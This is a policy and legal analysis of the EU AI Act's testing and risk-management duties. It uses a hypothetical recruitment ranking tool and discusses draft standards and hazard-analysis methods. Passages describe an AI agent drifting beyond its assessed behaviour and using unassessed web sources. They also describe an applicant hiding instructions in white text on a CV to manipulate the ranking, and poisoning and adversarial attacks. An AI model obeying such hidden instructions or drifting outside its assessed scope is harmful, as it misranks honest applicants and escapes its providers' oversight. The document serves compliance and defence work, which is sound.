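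The employer might not notice any of this, because it sees how the invited applicants perform but not how the rejected ones would have done. Since the groups are equally qualified, the people invited in the fifth quarter may do about as well as those invited in the first. According to Nolte and colleagues, researchers often measure consistency by how little a metric such as accuracy varies over time. If that metric were calculated only for invited applicants, the tool could look perfectly consistent. Inviting a few low-ranked applicants at random would supply some of the missing evidence.

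It is less clear whether the special rule applies if the provider retrains the tool itself and sends employers a new version each quarter. Nolte and colleagues associate the rule with online learning, in which a model continuously updates its own parameters. The figures in the table would be the same for both methods of updating. Article 10(2)(f) helps here because it requires providers to examine training data for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

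Even a tool that never changes can be part of a feedback loop. If people with career breaks hear that this employer rarely invites them to interviews, fewer will apply. Nolte and colleagues argue that a provider may have to address such loops under Article 15(1), which requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle.

Finding a feedback loop may require sensitive data, since an employer can't check whether a hiring tool disadvantages disabled applicants without knowing who is disabled. A new Article 4a in the Omnibus allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article specifically mentions outputs that influence later inputs. It does not require deployers to look for bias.

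### Robust against what?

A provider can't make a system resilient to everything, so it must decide which changes matter. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness is not a fixed property of a system. It asks what has to stay stable and under which changes, and the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. An existing technical report on neural networks, adopted at European level, instead describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which nobody could test.

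For the ranking tool, it is difficult even to decide what has to stay stable. It could be the order of all 400 applicants, which applicants are in the top ten, or the equal treatment of different groups. Suppose the tool judges 90% of digital CVs correctly but only 50% of scanned ones, and scans make up 5% of the total. Its overall accuracy is 88%, so it looks robust to scanning even though it misjudges half of the scanned CVs. Nolte and colleagues warn more generally that a model can appear more robust under one accuracy metric than under another.

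Tamponi and colleagues support their argument by comparing two studies of systems that detect disease in medical images. Both systems used the same broad type of neural network, and both studies measured how well the system separated diseased from healthy cases before and after a change. In the kidney cancer study, researchers manipulated the images with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained the system on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays.

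The comparison shows that similar systems can undergo very different robustness tests, but not that each system needed only the tests it got. The kidney cancer researchers also took their training and test images from different sources, so a change of hospital could have mattered in that study too. The framework also concentrates on changes to a system's inputs. When a recruiter stops checking the ranking, the inputs stay the same, yet this is one of the interactions most likely to harm applicants.

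The practical dispute is over who should specify the context. Tamponi and colleagues want field-specific standards that list likely disturbances, and a shared collection of methods that providers help update. They report that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. The Centre also expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

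Their criticism is persuasive for robustness, which depends heavily on context, and the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows for field-specific specifications. But field-specific standards would take more time, and even the general ones are late. Providers would also still have to search for risks themselves, because Article 9 covers foreseeable risks whether or not a standard names them. For example, a recruitment standard might list scanned CVs but miss a database that leaves dates blank.

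### Agents and a purpose fixed in advance

The context is even harder to specify for AI agents, which act through tools such as email, databases and web browsers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) describes a recruitment agent that screens and ranks CVs, books interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails. The Act has no separate category for agents, so this agent is high-risk for the same reason as the ranking tool.

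The Act's procedure depends on a provider being able to assess a system before sale, for a stated purpose and in a stated context, but an agent partly chooses its context as it works. Suppose the recruitment agent finds a gap in a CV, searches the web for an explanation and comes across the applicant's posts about a strike. Its purpose is still to rank applicants for office jobs, but it now uses a source that nobody assessed, and the applicant's political views may affect the ranking. A provider that gives an agent access to the open web can't list everything the agent might interact with.

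Nannini and colleagues examine when such changes in behaviour amount to a substantial modification, which would require a new conformity assessment. An agent's choice among documented tools is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented that behaviour. Learning from use by updating the model's parameters may be one if the initial assessment did not cover it. The hardest cases are what they call emergent drift, in which an agent combines its tools in unexpected ways or builds up a memory that gradually alters what it does.

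Memory also makes the rule on feedback loops harder to apply. An agent might keep notes on which applicants recruiters liked and use those notes to rank the next group. This can reproduce the loop in the table even though the model's parameters do not change. It is debatable whether such an agent "continues to learn" under Article 15(4). The rule's purpose suggests that it does, since the agent's biased outputs would influence later inputs, which the rule is meant to prevent.

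EU product law generally expects changes to happen at identifiable moments. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to that law, a software update makes a product new if it meets three conditions:

- It alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.
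- Someone then supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

An agent's memory can change every day without an update or a new sale. Nannini and colleagues call this the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification eases the problem somewhat because it does not require a new sale. But the provider must still be able to tell that a change has occurred and whether it affects compliance.

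Nannini and colleagues conclude that providers can't lawfully market high-risk agents whose drift they can't trace. Their paper dates from April 2026 and treats the requirements as already binding, but since the Omnibus they apply to recruitment agents only from December 2027. The reasoning still holds for that date, because a provider that can't distinguish random variation from a lasting change can hardly show that its agent performs consistently or remains compliant. The conclusion is less relevant to agents with a few fixed tools and no memory between sessions, which have little room to drift. The paper also cites a study by Rath that measured drift in systems of several agents. That drift progressed unevenly, in a way that current monitoring is not designed to detect.

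Providers had little official help with these questions. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and the Commission's help desk described its own thinking as "only preliminary". Nannini and colleagues advise saving versions of an agent's tool list, memory and rules at set intervals, comparing the agent's behaviour with what the provider originally assessed, and reassessing it when the difference passes a set threshold.

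A provider can also limit the environment. Nannini and colleagues stress that an instruction in the prompt is not a security control, because the model may fail to follow it. If the recruitment agent should not search the web, the provider should leave out the search tool. The provider could also give the agent read-only access to applications and let it draft emails that only a recruiter can send. It could then describe and assess nearly everything the agent can reach. But employers would get a less capable product, and a competitor might offer them one with fewer limits.

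## What testing does the Act require of high-risk systems?

Article 9 of the AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market. The article mentions reasonably foreseeable misuse only once, in a step about evaluating risks, and its sentences on testing refer to the system's intended purpose. A provider could therefore argue that it has to evaluate the risks of misuse but doesn't have to test for them. That argument has some support in the text but probably goes too far.

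### Article 9, step by step

According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, which shows the text as of July 2026, risk management is a continuous process with four steps, set out in Article 9(2):

- (a) The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the system for its intended purpose.
- (b) It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse".
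- (c) It evaluates other risks that appear in the data from post-market monitoring.
- (d) It adopts measures against the risks it identified under point (a).

Under point (a), the provider of the tool that ranks job applicants might find that it marks down people with career breaks. Under point (b), the provider would estimate how often this happens and how much harm it does, and would do the same for cases where recruiters reject applicants without reading their applications. Point (c) applies after release, for example when the provider learns from support requests that landlords are using the tool to choose tenants. Under point (d), the provider would change how the tool scores career breaks.

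Article 9(3) limits all this to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce.

Measures can also interfere with each other. A detailed explanation beside each score informs recruiters, but it may make them trust the ranking more and check it less. Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider such interactions and find an appropriate balance.

Under Article 9(5), the provider's measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The paragraph in effect ranks these measures. The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. For risks it can't eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If the software company could stop its tool from penalising career breaks, a warning in the manual isn't enough.

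Article 9(6) requires providers to test high-risk systems to find the right risk management measures. Testing must also ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15. Article 9(7) allows tests in real-world conditions, under the rules of Article 60, but doesn't require them.

Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system as appropriate throughout development, and in any event before it goes on sale. The provider must define its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" before testing. For example, the company might require that in at least 95% of test batches, applicants with a career break are at least 0.9 times as likely to reach the shortlist as equally qualified applicants without one. Fixing these figures first stops the company from choosing a pass mark to fit the results.

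The article doesn't prescribe a testing method or a minimum number of tests. It doesn't mention red-teaming or require testers to be independent of the provider.

### How misuse drops out of the text

Article 9(2)(d) requires measures only for the risks identified under point (a), which covers only intended use. On a literal reading, the software company could calculate that hundreds of qualified people will miss out on an interview because recruiters skip the required review, record the figure, and do nothing to prevent the harm.

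The testing requirements in Articles 9(6) and 9(8) also don't mention misuse. Article 9(6) requires consistent performance for the intended purpose, and Article 9(8) requires thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose".

This looks more like poor drafting than a deliberate scheme. Point (b) requires the provider to evaluate misuse risks that no earlier step requires it to identify. Point (c) requires it to evaluate risks found after release, again without requiring any measures. For intended use, the gap closes when the provider repeats the review, because a risk revealed by monitoring is by then known and so falls under point (a). Point (a) covers only intended use, so misuse risks never fall under it, however often the misuse happens.

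### What changed after the 2021 proposal

The Commission's April 2021 proposal treated misuse more explicitly than the final Act does. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reproduces the proposal's Article 9(4), the forerunner of today's Article 9(5). It required residual risk to be acceptable provided that people used the system for its intended purpose "or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". It also required the provider to tell users about the remaining risks. The final article contains neither rule. The table shows the main differences.

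| Subject | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk that must be acceptable | Any residual risk, in intended use or foreseeable misuse | The "relevant" residual risk, with no mention of misuse |
| Reduction through design | "As far as possible" | As far as "technically feasible" |
| Information for deployers | In particular about the risks in point (b), which include misuse | Whatever Article 13 requires |
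| Setting the provider must consider | The "environment" of intended use | The "presumable context" of intended use |

Much of this rewriting seems to come from a dispute about how far providers should have to reduce risks, rather than about misuse. The phrase "as far as possible" came from EU medical-device law, where the Commission had once interpreted it as excluding economic considerations. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered that unworkable for AI because a provider can always add another measure. The Council tried to limit Article 9 to the risks "most likely to occur", which would have excluded many rare but serious ones. Parliament wanted the article to cover "reasonably foreseeable" risks and to require providers to reduce them as far as technically feasible, and both phrases are in the Act.

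Parliament also wanted providers to involve experts and outside stakeholders, where relevant, when judging which risks are acceptable, but the final Act mentions this only in recital 65.

Lawmakers deleted words that had limited the test for acceptable risk to intended use and foreseeable misuse. A provider could argue that they did so to take misuse out of the test, but the deletion proves little either way. Without those words, Article 9(5) requires an acceptable "overall residual risk" and states no condition, and in ordinary language a product's overall risk includes what happens when people misuse it.

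### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a provider must analyse misuse but need not test for it. Lawmakers mentioned misuse in the step on evaluation but not in the sentences on testing, and courts usually assume such differences are deliberate. The definition in Article 3(57) of testing in real-world conditions likewise covers only testing a system for its intended purpose.

The narrow reading also has a practical advantage. A system has a limited set of intended uses but countless possible misuses, and it is hard to say what threshold would suit the misuses. For example, it is unclear how accurately a tool for office jobs should rank warehouse workers, since its provider never promised that it could rank them.

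Not every evaluation needs a test. The draft CEN-CENELEC standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, and notes that it can be obtained through observation, measurement, tests "or by other means". If recruiters keep telling the software company's support staff that they reject applicants without reading their applications, the company doesn't need an experiment to know that this happens.

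### The wide reading

On the wide reading, a provider has to test for misuse too, because it often can't evaluate the risk otherwise. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A provider may learn from support requests that recruiters skip the review, but not how much harm this causes.

Some invented figures show what is missing. Suppose that 12 of the 400 applicants for each post are well qualified, and that the tool ranks eight of them in the top ten. A recruiter who reviews the other applications can still find the remaining four. If recruiters skip that review for 30 of every 100 posts, they miss 30 × 4 = 120 well-qualified people, assuming a proper review would have found them all.

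The company could get the figure of 30 from usage logs, but it can learn the figure of four only by running the tool on applications that someone has judged independently. An ordinary performance test might not provide that second figure. If the company measured only the quality of the shortlists, it would find that eight out of ten people on them were well qualified and might be satisfied.

The requirement in Article 9(6) to test for compliance with the rest of the section gives the wide reading more support, since several of those requirements extend to misuse. Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks in foreseeable misuse as well as in intended use. Under Article 13(3), the instructions must describe foreseeable misuse that may lead to risks. Article 15(5) requires resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system works. The company can hardly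 show that its review screen guards against misuse if it has only watched careful recruiters use it, so it should also watch recruiters who are rushing to meet a deadline.

A test can show whether people understand a manual. For example, the company could give its instructions to ten recruiters and ask them which jobs the tool is for. In the draft risk-management standard, CEN-CENELEC list a user guide among the things a provider can test. A defender of the narrow reading could still reply that no test can ensure that a manual is complete, and that "aim to" describes a design goal, which the company can check by inspecting the screen.

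Recital 65 also supports the wide reading, because its limit on additional training of the system would be pointless if providers didn't have to take any measures against misuse. Article 9(5)(a) refers to risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", which means the whole paragraph and not just point (a). The evaluation of misuse in point (b) would serve no purpose if, as one could argue, a risk must be both identified and evaluated to count, and only point (a) requires identification.

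It would also fit badly with the role of Article 9. Schuett, writing about the 2021 proposal, describes the article as a backup, meant to catch the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. Article 9 would serve that purpose poorly if a provider could ignore misuse it had already found.

The wide reading is therefore more convincing, but it doesn't require a separate test for every conceivable misuse. A provider needs to test for a misuse if the risk depends on how the system or its users behave and existing evidence doesn't show that behaviour, or if the provider relies on a safeguard that might fail. For example, if the company blocks job descriptions for warehouse work, it should check that recruiters can't get round the block by advertising for a "logistics associate", but it need not measure how badly the tool would rank warehouse workers.

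### Two limits on the duty

The limit in Article 9(3) excludes fewer misuses from the duty than it might seem to. If an employer copies the ranking into its own spreadsheet and sends automatic rejections from there, the software company can't block this. But a clear warning might dissuade some employers, and Article 9(3) counts adequate technical information as a way to reduce risk. The word "reasonably" should excuse the provider from measures whose burden would far outweigh their benefit, but the provider will often need a test to show that this is the case. If half the employers in a trial change their plans after reading a warning, the warning can plainly reduce the risk.

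Under the limit in recital 65, the software company should not have to retrain its language model so that the tool also ranks warehouse workers well. A company that licenses its model might be unable to retrain it anyway. The company can still block certain uses, change the interface or improve the instructions, and it will often need to test whether these simpler measures work.

The case is harder when tests show that only retraining would make the risk acceptable. Article 9(5) requires an acceptable residual risk and the reduction of risks through "design and development", and a recital can't override an article. The company would therefore have trouble using the recital as a reason to skip retraining and sell a system whose risk it had itself found unacceptable. It could avoid retraining by restricting the product or not selling it.

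### What the draft standards add

Because Article 9 is so general, most providers will probably look to the harmonised standards for instructions. Anyone can read the contents list, the introduction and many of the definitions of prEN 18228 online, but the full draft costs at least €173.40 from DIN, the German member of CEN-CENELEC.

The draft has a separate clause on reasonably foreseeable misuse, 6.2.2, in the part on identifying risks. It comes after the clause on intended purpose and before the one on hazards and risk scenarios. Because misuse is considered at the start of the process, the draft seems to fill one of the gaps in Article 9(2).

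Clause 8, on testing, comes between the clauses on risk evaluation and risk control. It has sections on the test plan, on testing in real-world conditions, and on monitoring and reporting. CEN-CENELEC define a test plan as a detailed description of the test objectives, with the means and schedule for achieving them. The provider must keep a written plan in its risk management file. Monitoring is meant to ensure that the testing follows the plan, and a completion report summarises what the provider did. If the provider planned 500 tests and ran only 200, a reader could discover this by comparing the plan with the report.

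The draft also restores the connection that lawmakers deleted from the 2021 proposal. Its introduction calls for criteria for acceptable risk that cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. In a note to the definition of real-world testing, CEN-CENELEC state that checking conformity includes checking that the overall residual risk is acceptable for both. This favours the wide reading but can't settle the dispute, because a standard may require more than the law does and the note could still change before publication. The draft also lets each provider decide what level of risk is acceptable.

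CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, goes into more detail about kinds of tests. It supports Article 15(5), on attacks. Clause 11 covers tests for several of them:

- Poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data used to train the model
- Adversarial inputs, which an attacker designs to cause mistakes
- Attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting personal data from the model
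- Exploitation of the model or algorithm
- Combined attacks, including by red teams

The clause has sections on when in a system's life to test, on acceptance criteria, and on what the tester should assume an attacker knows. These assumptions about the attacker can decide the result, because the tool may resist an applicant who has read only the job advertisement but not a former employee who has seen the tool's internal instructions.

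The cybersecurity draft defines indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data that the system later processes. The applicant who hides instructions in white text on a CV fits this definition. A recruiter who words a job description so that older applicants rank lower fits the draft less easily, because it defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties" and the recruiter has legitimate access. Tests of this recruiter's behaviour would belong under the risk-management standard, although the introduction to the cybersecurity draft also mentions foreseeable misuse.

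Another weakness of the cybersecurity draft is that one of its notes describes cybersecurity risk in terms of harm to an organisation. When the hidden text pushes an honest applicant out of the top ten, it harms an individual, and the employer may never notice the loss. The draft's introduction does mention harm to fundamental rights, but a provider could run every test in clause 11 and measure only how often the attack succeeds, without measuring its effect on other applicants.

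CEN-CENELEC also allow providers to use an alternative when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if they justify the alternative in their technical documentation. A small company that can't inspect the model it licenses may depend heavily on this exception.

Neither draft properly covers the employer's database that leaves the end dates of current jobs blank. No attacker is involved, so the cybersecurity standard doesn't apply. The risk-management standard covers the process for handling such a risk, but the technical detail belongs in a standard on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the robustness standard as a new project that began on 4 August 2026.

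| Standard | Subject | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including misuse and testing | Draft of May 2026; the public enquiry in Germany ran from 11 September to 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft of May 2026, submitted for enquiry |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| EN 18229-5 (planned) | Robustness | Project begun in August 2026 |

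None of these gives a presumption of conformity yet, and there is no finished standard on accuracy either. After the enquiry, the standards bodies must address the comments and finish the text. The European Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. The robustness part has about 12 months to complete these steps before the Annex III duties begin. For comparison, the draft on risk management appeared three years after the Commission's first request. The committee presumably has earlier work on robustness to build on, but providers would be unwise to count on having this standard in time.

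### Who decides what goes into the standards

Many providers will do little more than the standards require, so the committee that writes them, JTC 21 of CEN and CENELEC, will have great influence over how much misuse testing takes place. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) describes a study of the committee's membership by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. Of 143 members, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together making up 55%, while 9% represented civil society.

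In July 2025 the group complained to the EU's Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the experts' employers, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents made public. The European Commission replied in February 2026 that the standards bodies are responsible for drafting. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not take part in the drafting. The Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

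The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. It has not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, as Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

Anjinho found no maladministration when she closed the case on 25 November 2026 with the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. But she asked the Commission to use its existing means to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The decision does not oblige the committee to publish its minutes.

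Engineers who build such systems know a lot about how customers misuse them, and the public parts of the draft on risk management lean towards the wide reading, which costs companies more. The number of company members therefore doesn't prove that the standards will be weak. But outsiders can't see who argued for the note on misuse, or who wants to remove it now that the German enquiry is over.

### Who checks the tests

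Like most Annex III providers, the provider of the ranking tool assesses its own compliance. Under Article 43, it compares its technical documentation with the requirements and signs a declaration of conformity. Annex IV requires the documentation to include testing procedures, metrics, test logs, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years.

A notified body that does the assessment examines the provider's documentation under Annex VII and can demand further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. Even a provider of biometric systems can choose self-assessment under Article 43(1) if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Outside checks before sale could therefore become rarer for biometric systems once standards cover all the requirements.

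Market surveillance authorities can ask any provider for its documentation and for the data used in training and testing. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system if the documents don't show whether someone has broken the law on fundamental rights. For example, an equality body that receives complaints from older applicants could ask for a test in which the job descriptions contain phrases such as "digital native", whether or not the software company had tested this itself.

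If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can order the provider to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand action when a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, so following a harmonised standard is not a complete defence.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk requirements is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A small software company with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000, and a corporation with a turnover of €2 billion at most €60 million. Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This could apply to a company that hands over its successful test reports and leaves out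 the failed ones.

An authority would struggle to fine a provider solely for not testing a misuse. Penalties need a clear legal basis, and the provider could point out that Article 9(6) and (8) never mention misuse. The authority would have a better case arguing that the provider had evaluated the risk under Article 9(2)(b) without adequate evidence, or that human oversight failed to meet Article 14. The provider would probably need test results to answer either charge.

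## How can a provider identify foreseeable misuse before release?

A provider can test only for misuse it has identified. If nobody at the software company has thought of landlords using the ranking tool to choose tenants, no test will show how the tool treats tenants. The AI Act requires providers to evaluate foreseeable misuse but doesn't prescribe a method for finding it. Such gaps are common in product safety. *Towards a conceptual model for the use of home healthcare medical devices* notes that two medical-device standards, ISO 14971 and the 2007 edition of IEC 62366, call for manufacturers to identify hazardous situations but don't detail a technique. Engineers in several industries have developed their own techniques, which AI providers can use.

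### What people already do

Misuse that has already happened is the easiest to find. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists places to look in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016): complaint files, incident databases, studies of earlier versions, and sales and training staff. For example, *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* reviewed incident reports from 2021 to 2023 on devices with the same FDA product code, and used the hazards found there to write scenarios for a test with anaesthetists.

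Providers of hiring tools have less to draw on. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies heavily on press reports, and newspapers don't report that a recruiter skipped a review. The provider's own logs are more useful. For example, if they show that 390 rejections went out two minutes after the ranking appeared, nobody read the applications.

A provider can't tell from logs alone why people behave as they do, so it also has to talk to them. The FDA recommends watching people use an existing product in their normal workplace and asking them about it while they use it. It also notes that people may find awkward subjects easier to discuss alone than in a group, which matters if the group includes a recruiter's manager.

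Complaints will come mostly from employers, because applicants who have never seen the tool can hardly report faults in it. The provider therefore has to seek out applicants, or the unions and disability organisations that represent them. An applicant might mention that a career adviser recommends pasting the job description into a CV in white text.

### Tasks, guide words and controls

A new product may have no logs or complaints to draw on, so the provider has to work out what could go wrong. Usability engineers start from what the user does. According to *Operational Validity in Decentralized Molecular Point-of-Care Diagnostics*, a manufacturer following IEC 62366-1 describes the users and their surroundings, breaks the use of the device into tasks, identifies the critical tasks (those where a mistake could cause harm), and documents the scenarios that could lead to that harm.

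The FDA suggests asking five questions about each task: what errors users might make, what circumstances might cause them, what harm might result, how to make the errors rarer, and how to make the harm less severe. For example, users may be told to open each application before rejecting anyone. A user with 400 files and a deadline might skip this step and miss good applicants. The provider could make this error rarer by removing the button that rejects everyone at once.

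Task analysis is good at finding slips and shortcuts by ordinary users. It tends to miss uses outside the intended process, such as ranking staff for promotion. It is also little help against sabotage and other abnormal use.

Chemical engineers developed a more mechanical technique, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes each step of a process and applies a fixed set of guide words to it, such as "no", "less", "late", "as well as" and "other than". For the recruiter's review, "no" means the review never happens, "less" means it stops after the first page, "late" means it happens after the rejections have gone out, and "as well as" means the recruiter also looks applicants up on social media. The guide words prompt the team to consider departures from the intended process that nobody would have raised otherwise. But the team considers one departure at a time, so it can miss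 harm that arises only when two harmless-looking departures coincide.

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, is meant for such combinations. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even if every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps:

- Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
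- Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom, and what information comes back.
- Identify unsafe control actions.
- Work out the scenarios that could cause them.

For the third step, Thomas (2013) distinguishes four ways a control action can be hazardous: someone fails to give a command that safety requires, gives an unsafe one, gives a safe one too early or too late, or stops a safe one too soon or applies it for too long. Losses can include harms other than injury. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, uses STPA and counts loss of fairness among the losses.

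STPA suits misuse that involves organisations and connected software. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Leveson and Thomas hold that it is quicker than older methods and finds more scenarios, though they are its leading advocates. The same paper warns that the number of items to analyse can grow exponentially. New practitioners may also get stuck on the last step, so *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for it, which is also meant to help reviewers find gaps.

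### Methods from security and road safety

Software developers commonly describe what a system does in use cases, such as "recruiter ranks applicants". Security engineers also write misuse cases, which describe what a hostile person wants to do, such as "applicant raises own rank". The analyst links each misuse case to the function it threatens and to a countermeasure.

Threat modelling is a broader method. The team diagrams how data moves through the system, marks where it arrives from untrusted sources, and asks what an attacker could do at each of those points. Many teams use Microsoft's STRIDE checklist, which covers spoofing an identity, tampering, denying one's actions, disclosing information, blocking a service and gaining extra privileges. For example, an uploaded CV comes from a stranger, so a team considering tampering would quickly think of instructions hidden in the CV.

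These methods find attacks that a usability team would probably never think of, but they are poor at finding misuse by customers. For example, a recruiter who words a job description so that older applicants rank lower is authorised to take every step, and no data crosses a boundary it shouldn't.

ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although no component has failed, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It separates direct from indirect misuse. Direct misuse can itself trigger dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, as when a driver switches on a motorway assistant in a town centre. Indirect misuse makes the consequences of such behaviour worse or harder to control. For example, if a driver watches a film while using the assistant on the motorway, the car drives no differently but nobody is ready to take over.

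The distinction applies well to the ranking tool. An employer that uses the tool for warehouse jobs may get a wrong ranking, while a recruiter who skips the review gets the usual ranking, but nobody catches its mistakes. Under the standard's guidance, analysts look for such cases by considering how a driver might fail to recognise a situation, misjudge it or act wrongly, including on purpose. But the standard excludes deliberate alteration of the system, which it calls feature abuse, and its model of one driver in one vehicle doesn't obviously cover an employer that sets a recruiter an impossible workload.

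### How much do these methods find?

Two teams analysing the same healthcare service can identify mostly different risks. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, ran two workshops on the same day for a London service that monitors patients on blood thinners. Each workshop had five participants, with jobs matched across the two groups. One group spent two hours on a structured what-if technique, a relative of HAZOP, and found 61 risks. The other spent six hours on failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team asks how each step could fail, and found 72. With partial matches counted as half, each group found only about a third of the other's risks. None of the FMEA group's 12 highest-rated risks had a full match on the other list.

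The overlap gives a rough idea of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists use the same reasoning to count fish. If two catches from a lake have few fish in common, the lake must hold many more. The workshops found 61 and 72 risks, with about 23 in common, which suggests a total of 61 × 72 / 23 ≈ 191. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula and got 190. Together the groups found about 110, so neither would have found about 80.

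The calculation assumes that every risk is equally easy to find. Obvious risks are easier to find, so the true total could well be higher. However, someone has to judge whether two differently worded risks match, and counting more of them as matches would lower the figure. The study does not show which method is better, because the groups differed in people and time as well as technique.

Scope may have mattered more than method. Both groups worked from a diagram of tasks that the service controlled. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks where patients moved between services, but both lists largely omitted those risks. A provider that draws its diagram around the ranking tool alone would similarly miss the employer's email program.

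*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two hospital teams' predictions about failures in the use of two antibiotics with real events. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' database, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident reported, so a team can evidently spend hours on elaborate failures and still miss a simple one.

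Analysts also disagree about how serious a risk is. Staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales for severity, frequency and ease of detection. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that, before the group met to agree on scores, members' scores for 17 of the failures differed by more than five points on at least one scale.

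Time is another obstacle. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* followed hospital units caring for children and adolescents for six months. Staff proposed 19 analyses and completed eight. They dropped seven others for lack of time.

These participants were analysing work they or their colleagues did every day. A software company knows much less about its customers' offices, so it probably wouldn't get better results. One workshop is too little evidence to claim that the list is complete. Potts and colleagues recommend combining several methods with incident data, which seems right for AI providers too.

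### Question lists and catalogues for the AI Act

Two recent papers offer help tailored to the Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) sets out guiding questions for providers of recruitment systems. Researchers at Italian universities wrote the questions with the compliance and development teams at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They split Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and attached 488 questions. The system they had in mind closely resembles the ranking tool and uses another company's language model without retraining it. It reads CVs, converts them into numerical form, scores them and produces a shortlist, and then a recruiter decides.

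Only one of the toolkit's questions on Article 9, question 9.2.b.3, requires the provider to list misuse scenarios, along with their likelihood, their potential harms, and where in the system the provider deals with them. The toolkit doesn't supply any scenarios, so this question doesn't help a provider that can't think of one. Some of the other questions are better prompts, such as the one about which languages the system supports. Each limit the provider lists in its answer suggests a possible misuse, because an employer might ignore that limit.

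The toolkit has had little testing. Punzi and colleagues work through a simplified example of the scoring function, with one question per article, and leave studies with real users to future work. Applicants and civil society groups did not help write the questions, and the researchers list involving them as another next step.

Schnitzer and colleagues compiled their catalogue of 40 risk sources by first splitting the Act's articles into individual requirements. They followed fixed rules, such as treating each "shall" as a separate duty. Four raters then wrote a short label for every AI-specific risk source they saw as underlying a requirement, and two researchers merged the resulting 107 labels into the final list.

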